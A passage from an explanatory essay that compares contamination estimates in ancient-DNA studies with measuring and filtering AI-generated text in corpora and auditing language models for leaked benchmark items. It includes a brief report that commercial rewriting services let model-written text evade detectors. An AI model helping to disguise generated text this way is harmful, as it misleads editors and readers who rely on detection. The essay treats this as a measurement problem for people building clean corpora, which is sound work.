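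In males, the X chromosome provides a separate check. A man has only one, so all his fragments that cover a given position should show the same letter. Suppose a geneticist looks at positions where people often differ and finds that 50 of 10,000 readings, or 0.5%, disagree with the majority. At neighbouring positions, where nearly everyone has the same letter, 0.1% disagree, so she puts that much down to reading errors. A stranger's DNA would disagree at, say, 20% of the variable positions. Then

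contaminated fraction = (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (20 − 0.1) = 2%

with an interval of about 1.4% to 2.8% if the error rate is right. The formula is the one that turns a detector's flags into an estimate of prevalence.

Contamination estimates from mitochondrial DNA and the X chromosome may not match, because bone and skin contain different proportions of mitochondrial and chromosomal DNA. Careful teams therefore use several methods. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026) lists estimates from mitochondrial DNA, the Y chromosome, two kinds of damage analysis, and a comparison with present-day populations.

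A corpus builder could draw 500 documents at random and trace each one to its author and drafts. If five turn out to be generated, the residual contamination is about 1%, with an interval of 0.4% to 2.3%. If none do, the contamination could still be as high as 0.6%. Reporting that bound is much more informative for users than calling the corpus "clean".

### Two studies of one Neanderthal

In 2006 two teams published DNA from the chromosomes of the same Neanderthal fossil. James Noonan's team found no sign that Neanderthals had contributed to the ancestry of modern Europeans. Richard Green's team, with about twenty times as much DNA, published results that suggested extensive interbreeding. *Inconsistencies in Neanderthal Genomic DNA Sequences* (Wall and Kim, 2007) reanalysed both datasets with a single method. Noonan's data gave a date of 325,000 years ago for the split between Neanderthals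 and modern Europeans, and Green's gave 35,000. Distinct Neanderthal fossils go back at least 250,000 years. With the split fixed at 325,000 years, Green's data implied that Europeans got 94% of their ancestry from Neanderthals.

Wall and Kim then sorted Green's fragments by length. Fragments of 50 letters or fewer gave a result like Noonan's, but those of more than 100 letters were closer to the modern human genome than two Hausa people from West Africa are to each other. Old DNA should be short, so they suspected that many of the long fragments were modern.

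One estimate of the modern contamination in Green's data uses positions where living people carry either an older or a newer DNA letter. The newer letter appeared 32.9% of the time in the data as a whole and 21.8% of the time in the short fragments, and would appear 37.0% of the time in purely modern DNA. If the short fragments were clean, the contaminated fraction was (32.9 − 21.8) ÷ (37.0 − 21.8), or 73%, with an interval of 51% to 97%. A second method gave 78%, with an interval of 70% to 88%.

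Those intervals allow for chance but not for mistaken assumptions, and Wall and Kim, who had assumed no interbreeding, called the estimates "very approximate". Heavy contamination should also have reduced the number of mutations found only in the Neanderthal, most of which come from damage, but the two datasets had nearly the same number. A higher rate of reading errors in Green's data might explain that. 78% contamination fitted the data alone only modestly better than no contamination and 94% Neanderthal ancestry. Wall and Kim preferred contamination largely because fossils and mitochondrial DNA made the alternative implausible.

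Green's team confirmed the contamination in 2009 and identified where it had occurred. Knapp and colleagues report that both teams' extracts contained very little modern DNA when they left the clean room, but that Green's picked up more while staff prepared it for sequencing in an ordinary laboratory. Tests of the extract before that step could not have detected this later contamination.

For the draft Neanderthal genome of 2010, the team attached a short synthetic label to every fragment inside the clean room. According to the 2011 explainer *Q&A*, they then used only labelled fragments and checked for contamination in three ways. The genome showed that Neanderthals had interbred with modern humans. Hawks (2010), in *My reactions on the publication of the first draft Neandertal genome*, puts the Neanderthal share of ancestry at between 1% and 4%. Green's first dataset had also pointed to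 this interbreeding, but contamination had enormously inflated the signal. A signal of a few percent is believable only if contamination is well below that.

Corpus builders could also use such a label by recording a digital fingerprint of each document when it arrives. Any document whose fingerprint is not on record must then have been added or changed later.

### Text without a damage clock

Text has no equivalent of cytosine decay. A sentence written in 1995 has the same characters today, and its vocabulary and spelling are poor evidence of its age because a model can imitate the prose of 1995.

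Editors can filter by style, but this distorts a corpus more than filtering by damage distorts a genome. The damage filter is also biased, because it favours fragments that originally had a C near one end, and the fragments it keeps contain wrong letters that analysts have to mask. But whether a cytosine decayed has little to do with whose ancestor the Neanderthal was, whereas style is often what the users of a corpus want to measure.

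Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 essays, all written by people, and 20 of them use the word "delve". A detector wrongly flags half of those 20 and 1% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is only about 2%, but removing the flagged essays cuts the share with "delve" from 2% to 1%, so anyone who counts words in the filtered corpus will conclude that people use "delve" half as often as they do. An editor can look for this error by running the same filter on essays written before ChatGPT and comparing word counts before and after filtering.

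## The case for certifying text by detection

Most text reaches an editor without drafts, witnesses or a reliable date, so the editor can judge it only by its wording. Detection is the only one of the four responses that works on such text. It is also fast, and Visokay and colleagues ran an open detector on about 30 web pages a second, or five million pages in two days. The case for detection is strong when the goal is to estimate how much of a collection is generated, but much weaker when the goal is to remove the generated text.

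### How detectors work

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Open Pangram, a free research version of the commercial detector Pangram, started out as Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. Its developers trained it on texts written by people, edited by a model or written entirely by a model. They adjusted it until its score, which runs from 0 for human to 1 for generated, came close to the known degree of AI involvement. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) showed that edited text differs measurably from both human and fully generated text, so an intermediate score can reflect partial AI involvement.

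In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they trained an earlier version of the classifier to mislabel fewer human texts as AI-generated. They looked for human texts that it mislabeled, had a language model write a counterpart to each, and trained the classifier on both.

A classifier gives a high score to text that resembles its machine-written training examples more than its human-written ones, so it can miss text from a model unlike any it was trained on. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the third version of the Pangram classifier on text from five generations of OpenAI models. The classifier detected text from the three newest but not from davinci-002 and babbage-002, older models that continue a text instead of answering requests.

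Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It uses two closely related language models to measure how surprising a text is. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the less probable the actual word, the greater the surprise. Generated text is usually unsurprising, because models mostly pick probable words. But the subject matters too. A model's story about a dentist on a submarine contains some odd words, while a person's rental contract contains hardly any. Binoculars therefore divides by the surprise that a model's own choices would cause at the same points in the text:

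score = surprise at the actual words ÷ surprise expected from a model's words

If the actual words average 2.4 (the perplexity) and the expected figure is 3.2 (the cross-perplexity), the Binoculars score is 2.4/3.2, or 0.75, which suggests that a machine wrote the text. A person writing on the same subject might average 3.3, for a score just over 1. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, text from GPT-4o averaged 0.745, and Binoculars flagged all of it. When they wrapped the same text in web-page code, the average rose to 0.823 and Binoculars flagged only 88.6%.

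Word-frequency methods estimate the share of generated text in a whole collection rather than judging single documents. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used one on biomedical abstracts in 2025. Suppose that 10% of abstracts contained at least one of a group of tell-tale words before ChatGPT, and 22% do now. If every generated abstract contained one, generated abstracts would make up (22 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or about 13%. If only half of them did, the share would be (22 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 30%. The method therefore gives a minimum, as long as people haven't started using the words more in their own writing. To estimate the share itself, the analyst needs samples of generated abstracts.

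Some words are very strong signals of AI use, but these signals fade over time. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in text that a model has edited as in human text. In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted how often 27 typical AI words and phrases appeared on web pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and was still 26 two years later. Over those two years, the share of .com pages that their classifier flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, an increase that anyone relying on the word list would have missed.

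Developers can also plant a signal, called a watermark, in a model's output. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Anyone with the key can count how many words in a text come from the favoured half. In a 200-word text by a person, about 100 should. The probability of 140 or more doing so by chance is below one in ten million. Because the false positive rate can be calculated this way, nobody needs a sample of human writing to measure it.

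A corpus builder could use watermarks to throw out some generated text with great confidence, but not to certify that the rest is human. Many models don't add watermarks, editing weakens them, and she can check only for those whose keys she has.

### Counting generated text

A detector with known error rates can measure a population well even if it is often wrong about individual texts. Suppose a share P of the texts is generated. The detector flags those at its sensitivity, S, and flags human texts at its false positive rate, F. Then

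share flagged = P × S + (1 − P) × F

Collecting the terms in P and dividing by S − F gives the formula that the editor used on her pile of essays:

P = (share flagged − F) ÷ (S − F)

Suppose a magazine receives 5,000 stories and its detector flags 1,000, or 20%. The same detector flags 2% of the stories the magazine received in 2019 and 80% of the test stories that its staff generated. The true share of generated stories is then (20 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 23%. With 5,000 stories, chance moves the result by only about 1.4 points either way.

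Mistakes about the error rates matter more. If the false positive rate were really 4%, the answer would be 21%, and if the sensitivity were 60%, it would be 31%. The magazine can measure its false positive rate on old stories, but it can't measure sensitivity in a comparable way, because nobody has a labelled sample of the generated stories that people sent in. The staff must assume that their own test set resembles those stories.

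Visokay and colleagues applied this reasoning to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They sampled separately from six tiers of sites, ranging from widely linked platforms to dog-walking services and personal pages. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 served as blanks, giving a false positive rate for each kind of page. Among English-language pages in these older snapshots, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% and 4.9%, respectively.

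Sensitivity had to be measured on benchmark collections of generated text. Excluding collections that overlapped with a detector's own training data lowered Open Pangram's measured sensitivity on fully generated English text from 90% to about 73%. Using the higher figure would have understated prevalence by roughly a fifth.

Their estimate for August 2026 is 23.6% of pages, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

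That interval understates the uncertainty. After 2021, a rise in flags could mean more generated text or more false flags on human text, and the flags alone don't distinguish the two. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates shifted once, after the last blank, and then stayed constant. Varying the other details of the model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a pilot on a smaller sample, they let the false positive rate drift continuously. That model fitted the data about as well and gave estimates from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

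Binoculars, the second detector, also helped less than hoped. It caught 34% to 73% of the generated text in the benchmarks but was close to uninformative on real web pages, where it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The 24% figure therefore rests mainly on one detector. Detector error would not easily explain the steep rise, but the figure itself could be off by several percentage points.

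### Why the estimates for the web differ

Two other studies from 2026 arrived at 10% and 35%.

| | Bestvater and colleagues | Visokay and colleagues | Dolezal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 10% | 24% | 35% |
| Date | July 2026 | August 2026 | Mid-2025 |
| Pages | English, of any age | All languages, of any age | English, newly archived |
| Text scored | All text on the page | Main text of at least 500 characters | Longest paragraph, at least 100 words |
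| Detector | Open Pangram | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Pangram, version 3 |
| Correction for errors | No | Yes | No |

The 35% is higher mainly because it covers new pages, while the other two figures include old ones. Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI in 35% of the pages in their July 2026 sample that were newer than ChatGPT. Their two figures are consistent if about a quarter of all pages are that new, since their detector flagged about 1% of pages even from before ChatGPT. The match with Dolezal and colleagues is partly coincidence, though. The samples are a year apart, and according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those are not a random selection.

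The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, and it is wider for English pages alone. Bestvater and colleagues sampled only English pages, for which Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%. Correcting for detector errors closes little of the gap. With a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72%, roughly what Open Pangram achieves on a benchmark, Pew's 10% becomes (10 − 1) ÷ (72 − 1), or about 13%.

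The choice of text matters more. Visokay and colleagues excluded the 42% of captures with too little main text, such as login pages, and removed menus from the rest before scoring them. They calculate that without these steps their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. The remaining difference may come from each team's score threshold for flagging a page.

An editor should therefore use the estimate that matches the text she is collecting. For recent English prose, the mid-2025 estimate of 35% is the closest of the three, but it is probably too low by now.

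The three studies are also less independent than they look, because all of them used detectors from Pangram. Visokay and colleagues found that the company's newest detector, Pangram 4, missed 36% of the benchmark texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that it caught. If Pangram's methods can't detect some kind of generated text, all three estimates are too low.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable, since an error that affects every group alike mostly cancels out. Visokay and colleagues put prevalence at 29.5% on .com pages and about 6% on .edu and .gov pages, and Bestvater and colleagues found the same ranking with a simpler method. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% overall, but only 1.7% at papers with a circulation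 above 100,000. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but they also compared it with GPTZero on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98% of the articles that Pangram labeled human and 78% of those it labeled generated. Neither detector's errors could plausibly produce a fivefold difference between large and small papers.

### Filtering a corpus

An analyst who knows a detector's average error rate can subtract the expected number of false flags from a total without knowing which flags are false. But an editor has to keep or discard each text, and the average rate isn't enough to tell whether a particular flag is false. Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026, when the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the matter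 was still unsettled when they wrote about the case.

Suppose an editor collects 10,000 pages at a prevalence of 24%, so that 2,400 are generated and 7,600 are human. Her detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It removes 2,160 generated pages and 76 human ones. She keeps 7,764 pages, of which 240 are generated, so the residual contamination is 3.1%. In general,

residual contamination = P × (1 − S) ÷ [P × (1 − S) + (1 − P) × (1 − F)]

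Filtering has removed most of the machine-generated text, but the result still can't be certified as human. Reducing the machine-generated share to 1% would require a detector with a sensitivity of about 97%, and reducing it to 0.1% would require about 99.7%. The false positive rate determines how much human writing the filter discards, but hardly affects the purity of what it keeps.

Starting from a cleaner source can help as much as using a better detector. On .gov pages, where prevalence is about 6%, the same 90% detector would leave 0.6%. Detection is useful here for choosing where to collect pages before filtering them.

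Detection is much harder in languages other than English. Pangram lists English as Open Pangram's language, and Visokay and colleagues measured its sensitivity at only 36% on a benchmark in other languages. If 17% of pages without English are contaminated, as they estimate, and the false positive rate is 1%, filtering with Open Pangram would only reduce contamination to about 12%. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same texts, so filtering with it would reduce contamination to about 6%.

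### Edited and rewritten text

These calculations treat sensitivity as one number, but it depends heavily on how people use a model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* measures this effect using 642 research abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, improve the prose of each abstract and, separately, write a new abstract from the article. They then ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on all the abstracts.

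| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2013–15 abstracts with improved prose | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–25 abstracts with improved prose | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts from the articles, both periods | 97% | 84–85% |
| Model-written or model-edited text after commercial rewriting | 2–3% | 4% |

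The detectors flagged none of the 306 old abstracts, so each one's false positive rate on this kind of writing is probably below 1%. Most of the flags on recent abstracts therefore look like real AI use, unless scientists' own style has changed a lot. The share flagged varied widely by field, with Pangram flagging 2% of recent abstracts in chemistry and 27% in theology.

The correction formula helps explain why the two detectors disagree about the recent abstracts. If the scientists who used AI mostly had it polish their own drafts, the third row of the table gives the sensitivities. The estimated share of abstracts written with AI help is then 14.9 ÷ 64.4, or 23%, from Pangram and 8.9 ÷ 37.6, or 24%, from GPTZero. If they mostly had a model write the abstract, the estimates are 15% and 11%. The close match in the first case fits the idea that polishing is more common, but it could be a coincidence,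 since GPTZero's figure rests on about 30 flagged abstracts.

The researchers describe the improved abstracts as lightly edited and regard the high flag rates as a danger to honest students. The concern is fair for a university that permits such help. But the prompt asked for a rewrite with at least some changes and did not limit the model to correcting grammar. A model's rewrite of a person's abstract contaminates a corpus of human writing, so an editor should worry about the rewrites that detectors miss. On the older abstracts, Pangram missed 36% and GPTZero missed 62%.

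The editor also has to decide how much machine editing to allow in a text. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on essays with a known share of machine-written words. Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of the essays in which a model wrote less than a quarter of the words. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the essays in which a model wrote more than three-quarters of the words. The editor's choice of detector therefore also determines what counts as generated text, even if she doesn't intend it to.

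The last row of the table shows the worst result for filtering. The researchers ran the abstracts through a commercial service that rewrites text to evade detectors, and afterwards both detectors missed at least 96% of the text that a model had written or edited. If all 2,400 generated pages in the editor's 10,000 had gone through a service like that, a detector that caught 4% of them would remove 96. She would keep 9,828 pages, 23% of them generated, compared with 24% before filtering.

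Nobody knows how much text on the web has had this treatment, but if only one generated page in ten had, her overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%, and the residual contamination would rise from 3.1% to 5.6%. She can't detect this drop with blanks, because they only reveal false positives. The prevalence estimates would miss it too, because rewritten pages would count as human.

Detectors do improve. Pangram's *Model Card* (2026) reports that version 3.3, released in May, catches more text from rewriting services than the version used in this experiment. The services can adapt too, so an editor can't rely on a sensitivity measured a year ago.

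### Theoretical limits

Some researchers argue that detection must eventually fail, however well detectors are built. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) summarises the best-known argument, which comes from Sadasivan and colleagues. It relies on the total variation distance between model and human writing. This is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a model's output falls in the set and the probability that a person's writing does. The distance is 1 if models and people never write the same text, and 0 if they write every text equally often.

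The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its sensitivity is the probability that a model's output falls in the set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a person's writing does. So, by definition,

sensitivity − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

If the distance is 0.3, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 31% of generated text. Garland reports that Sadasivan and colleagues estimated distances of 0.2 to 0.4 for 300-token passages (roughly 200 words) from GPT-3 models.

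The inequality also means that a detector's success sets a minimum distance between the two kinds of text. Pangram caught 97% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch and flagged none of the 306 old human ones, so the distance between them must be around 0.95 or more. The bound therefore hardly limits detectors on unedited prose from that model. It would start to matter if developers trained models to write more like people, or if people edited the output thoroughly. The near-total misses after commercial rewriting don't prove that the bound already applies there, because a better detector might still find a difference.

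Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan's group that even a small distance between human and machine text is enough for reliable detection if there are many samples. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the number, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the number by a hundred.

This reply helps an editor judge a website with thousands of articles if she can assume they all come from the same source. It doesn't help with a single essay from a stranger. Splitting the essay into sentences doesn't solve the problem, because the sentences aren't independent samples, which the mathematics requires. The reply also doesn't help with a site that mixes human and generated articles, because she may learn that some are generated but not which ones.

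Garland raises another difficulty, which doesn't depend on how good the models are. Both earlier results compare a model with a single human style, but people write differently, and an assessor usually doesn't know how a particular person writes. Suppose that the writing of 10% of students is within a distance of 0.05 of a model's output. If a detector catches 80% of generated essays, it must flag at least 75% (80 − 5) of those students' own essays. Across all students, that is a false positive rate of at least 7.5%, or at least 750 false accusations if 10,000 honest students each hand in an essay.

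A rule that protects every individual limits detection even more. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, and the student whose writing is closest to the model's is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of generated essays (0.01 + 0.05).

Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and other evidence suggests they are too pessimistic for ordinary web text. Pangram 4 flagged two of Visokay and colleagues' 20,100 old web pages, whereas an average false positive rate of 7.5% would have meant about 1,500. Very few of those pages' writers can have a style that the detector confuses with a model's. But an average over the web can hide a small group of writers with a high false positive rate, and web pages are a poor guide to essays by people who are still learning English.

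### Which human writers a filter removes

Garland cites a 2023 study in which seven detectors flagged 61.3% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Those were early detectors, and Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram was not biased against non-native writers. But Pangram's model card from May 2026 lists fewer false positives on non-native English as an improvement, so the earlier version must have made some. Both reports come from the company that sells the detector.

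Visokay and colleagues' old web pages provide an independent example. Open Pangram falsely flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the mixed-language ones. At those rates, a clean collection of 600 English-only pages and 400 mixed ones would lose 27 and 114 of them, respectively, and the mixed share would fall from 40% to 33%. The false flags cluster on particular sites, so page templates may explain them more than anything about the writers does, but the corpus loses those writers' pages either way.

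A different detector would remove different people's writing. Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of the mixed pages, but it flagged 6.9% of the shortest English pages and 1.3% of the longest. Open Pangram flagged 3.7% of the shortest and 5.9% of the longest. Discarding every page that either detector flags would catch more generated text, but it would also remove more human text. The two detectors' false flags hardly overlapped on old English pages, so the combined filter would remove about 7% of human pages, compared with 4.5% for Open Pangram alone.

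An editor can test her filter on old text separately for each group of writers, publish the share it removes from each, and collect more text from the groups that lost the most. This restores only the amount of text from those groups, because every replacement has to pass the same filter. If the filter discards the most formulaic essays by non-native writers, essays like those will still be missing.

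## The case for auditing models for leaked test items

Even an evaluator who is certain that people wrote her test items may not know whether the items are exposed, meaning that they were in the model's training data in some form. No detector can help, because leakage leaves no mark on the items. She has to examine the training data or, if the developer won't share it, the model itself.

### Searching the training data

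An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test items. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes how the developers of a small model did this for six benchmarks. They rejected a training example if it shared 13 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) with a test item and the two also matched closely overall. The final check removed 23 examples, 11 of which overlapped with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

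A match is strong evidence that the text was in the data, but the search can miss a paraphrase or translation, which may not share 13 tokens in a row with the original. The developers say that their check doesn't prove the data is clean. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that false alarms also occur. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search will find them in any training set that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers aren't there.

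Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it for test items and have to take the developer's word for the result. Oren and colleagues note that developers' filters have failed because of bugs, that they cover only the benchmarks the developer chose, and that some developers release models without any contamination study. All the methods that don't search the training data look for traces of the test items in the model.

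### Token probabilities

Training on a text tends to raise the probabilities that a model assigns to the text's tokens. Membership inference uses this effect to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version flags any text whose tokens have high probability on average, but formulaic text can meet that test even if the model wasn't trained on it. The Min-K% method therefore averages over only the least probable tokens, because a text from the training data should contain few tokens with very low probability. Other versions compare the text's overall probability with how far a file-compression program can shrink the text, or with the probability assigned by a second model that wasn't trained on it.

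Early tests made these methods look better than they were. One test of Min-K% used Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as seen texts and later articles as unseen ones. Min-K% ranked the seen article above the unseen one in about 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with seen and unseen articles from the same period, and the figure fell to about 50%. The paper then compared unseen articles from before 2023 with the later ones. Min-K% again ranked the older article higher in about 70% of pairs, even though the model had trained on neither group, so in the first test it had mostly been distinguishing old articles from new ones.

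Developers train on trillions of tokens and often use each text only once, so a single text has very little effect on the model. Auditors therefore usually can't use membership inference to determine whether a particular question leaked. But a leak is clear without a statistical test when a model recites the test items, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did with nearly all of HumanEval.

### The order of the items

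Auditors can learn more from a whole benchmark than from one item. Oren and colleagues' test uses the order of the questions in a benchmark's public file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. A model that has memorised parts of the file will predict question 18 better after question 17 than after question 402.

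In the basic version of the test, the auditor shuffles the questions 99 times and uses the model to compute the probability of the published order and of each shuffle. If the model never saw the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. The auditor therefore knows the false positive rate without measuring it on clean models or clean text. A faster version splits the file into about 50 blocks and tests whether each block's published order is consistently more probable than its shuffles are on average.

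To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text plus ten benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared ten or more times in the training data and missed all three that appeared once. In further runs, it became reliable when a benchmark appeared about four times.

The false positive rate holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary, and many benchmarks group related questions together. MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, consists of 57 files. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of them because the test flagged those files on one of two control models, neither of which could have trained on MMLU. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several models with about 7 billion parameters and flagged a number of multilingual benchmarks, including XQUAD, which asks several questions about each passage. Any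 model might assign higher probability to questions about the same passage when they appear together. But the test did not flag the base version of Gemma 7B, which is some evidence against that explanation.

### Adding up weak signals

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts. Suppose training on a text raises its membership score by a tenth of a standard deviation. A seen text would then score higher than an unseen one only 53% of the time. But the averages of 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts would typically differ by 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would put the seen texts that far ahead in about one in 80 audits.

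Maini and colleagues illustrate the method with a writer who suspects that a developer trained on her books. She supplies passages from the books and, for comparison, unpublished drafts of the same kind. An auditor computes many membership scores for both sets, uses half of the texts to learn which scores separate them, and tests whether the combined score also separates the other half. On models with known training data, 1,000 texts were enough to distinguish the training portion of each collection from a randomly withheld portion. When both sets came from the withheld portion, the method detected no difference.

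*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a version of dataset inference that needs only the model's written output. It does not cover cases in which the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts, which would exclude many benchmarks that leaked only in part.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a method that needs no separate comparison set. The auditor measures how well the model predicts an item, then places another item from the same dataset before it and measures again. The extra item usually helps when the dataset is unfamiliar to the model, because it shows the format and style, but when the dataset is familiar it adds little and can disrupt what the model has memorised. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that the model predicts less well with the extra item, so a model that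 does worse on 850 of 1,000 items scores 85%.

Zawalski and colleagues treat contamination scores above 80% as a warning. Most datasets not seen in training scored below 20%, though some reached 60%. Across 13 models, seen datasets almost always scored higher than unseen ones. But a high score doesn't prove that the dataset itself was in the training data, because a model trained further on some MMLU questions also scored high on MMLU questions it had never seen.

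### Comparing scores

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) needs neither training data nor token probabilities. It defines contamination by its effect, so a model counts as contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on similar questions would predict. The auditor tests the model on both the original benchmark and a reference benchmark, which may contain reworded questions, new questions of the same kind, or a different test of the same skill. Because one benchmark may be harder than the other, the auditor also runs other models on both. In the paper's example, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark. The other models' results suggest it should get 37% on the original, but it gets 72%, which is 35 points higher.

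Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models they had deliberately trained on benchmark items or paraphrases of them. Using new questions of the same kind, ConStat flagged 60. Using reworded questions, it flagged 41 of the 46 models trained on the original wording. Because all 61 models were contaminated, the experiment measures sensitivity but not the false positive rate.

An excess can have causes other than leakage. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points higher than expected on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the reference was a multiple-choice maths test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format explains this, because GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning while the other test required an immediate answer. ConStat can also miss leakage that affects all the models about equally, since none of them stands out.

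| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search | The training data | Matching text was in the data, perhaps from a shared source |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | The model finds this text unusually predictable |
| Item-order test | Token probabilities and a benchmark in arbitrary order | The model very probably trained on the file in its published order |
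| LLM Dataset Inference | Token probabilities and an unseen, closely matched comparison set | The model probably trained on the items, if the match is good |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | The model has learned this dataset or something much like it |
| ConStat | Scores on two benchmarks, for this model and others | The score is higher than the model's other results predict |

### What outsiders can do alone

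The best argument for auditing is that an outsider can do it without the developer's permission and without trusting the developer. It also works on benchmarks already public and models already in use, when it is too late to keep the items secret. The item-order test has a false positive rate that anyone can verify, and dataset inference can find a signal across a thousand items that is undetectable in any one of them.

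But most of these methods need token probabilities, and the companies behind the leading models reveal few or none. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea behind CoDeC to models that return only text. They ask the model for the next token at 16 chosen points in each of 100 documents, with and without related documents in front, and count how often the added text makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. This takes at most 3,200 requests. On 11 open models, the method separated seen from unseen datasets about as well as CoDeC.

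The method did not work on the commercial models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied like a chat assistant instead of continuing the document, and gave the right token at only about 1% of the points. For Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were probably in their training data scored close to datasets from 2026. Auditors may not need a developer's cooperation to use the method, but they do need a feature that lets them write the start of the model's reply. Developers can remove this feature, and some providers have already done so for newer models.

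### Why audits went wrong

Zarzecki and colleagues tested the three methods on 25 models. The methods gave 201 correct answers out of 335, compared with about 168 expected from tossing a coin. Each method failed for a different reason.

Zarzecki and colleagues tested LLM Dataset Inference in a controlled task. They took 2,000 documents at a time from four parts of the Pile, a large public training collection, and used the method to judge whether Pythia models of four sizes had trained on them. The method was right in 28 of 32 tests. In the other four, it failed to recognise web pages that the models had trained on.

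The results were worse on real benchmarks. Many benchmarks have separate training and test questions. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, trained it on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. The flags were probably triggered by modest differences in difficulty or style between each benchmark's training and test questions, so the correct flags on GSM8K are weak evidence too. In these 18 tests, an auditor who always answered "not trained" would have been right 15 times, while LLM Dataset Inference was right 12 times and CoDeC 9.

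Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to replace unseen text with generated text. A small model is trained on some of the documents and generates new endings for others, and these endings become the comparison set. When the small model was trained on only 2,000 documents, its imitations were poor. A classifier given only the text could rank a real ending above a synthetic one in roughly 80% to 90% of pairs, and this difference hid any sign that the audited model had been trained on the real text. The method was right in 12 of 32 tests. With endings from a generator trained on nearly all of the relevant data, the classifier could barely tell real from synthetic, and the method was right in 23 of 32 tests. Ordinary benchmarks don't contain enough text to train a generator that good.

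CoDeC flagged every document in the controlled task, including those the models had not seen, so it was right in exactly half of the tests. It responds to a model's familiarity with a source, and the seen and unseen documents came from the same sources. It is therefore unsuitable for certifying a test set when the developer legitimately trained on the matching training questions.

CoDeC is more useful for comparing several models on one dataset, because the dataset's peculiarities affect all of them. Zarzecki and colleagues compared models from Google, Alibaba and Meta this way. Google's Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores, and it was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K's training questions. Every model faced the same questions, so differences between the two sets of questions can't easily explain that result. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google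 did not train Gemma 3 on GSM8K's training questions.

### The need for a clean comparison set

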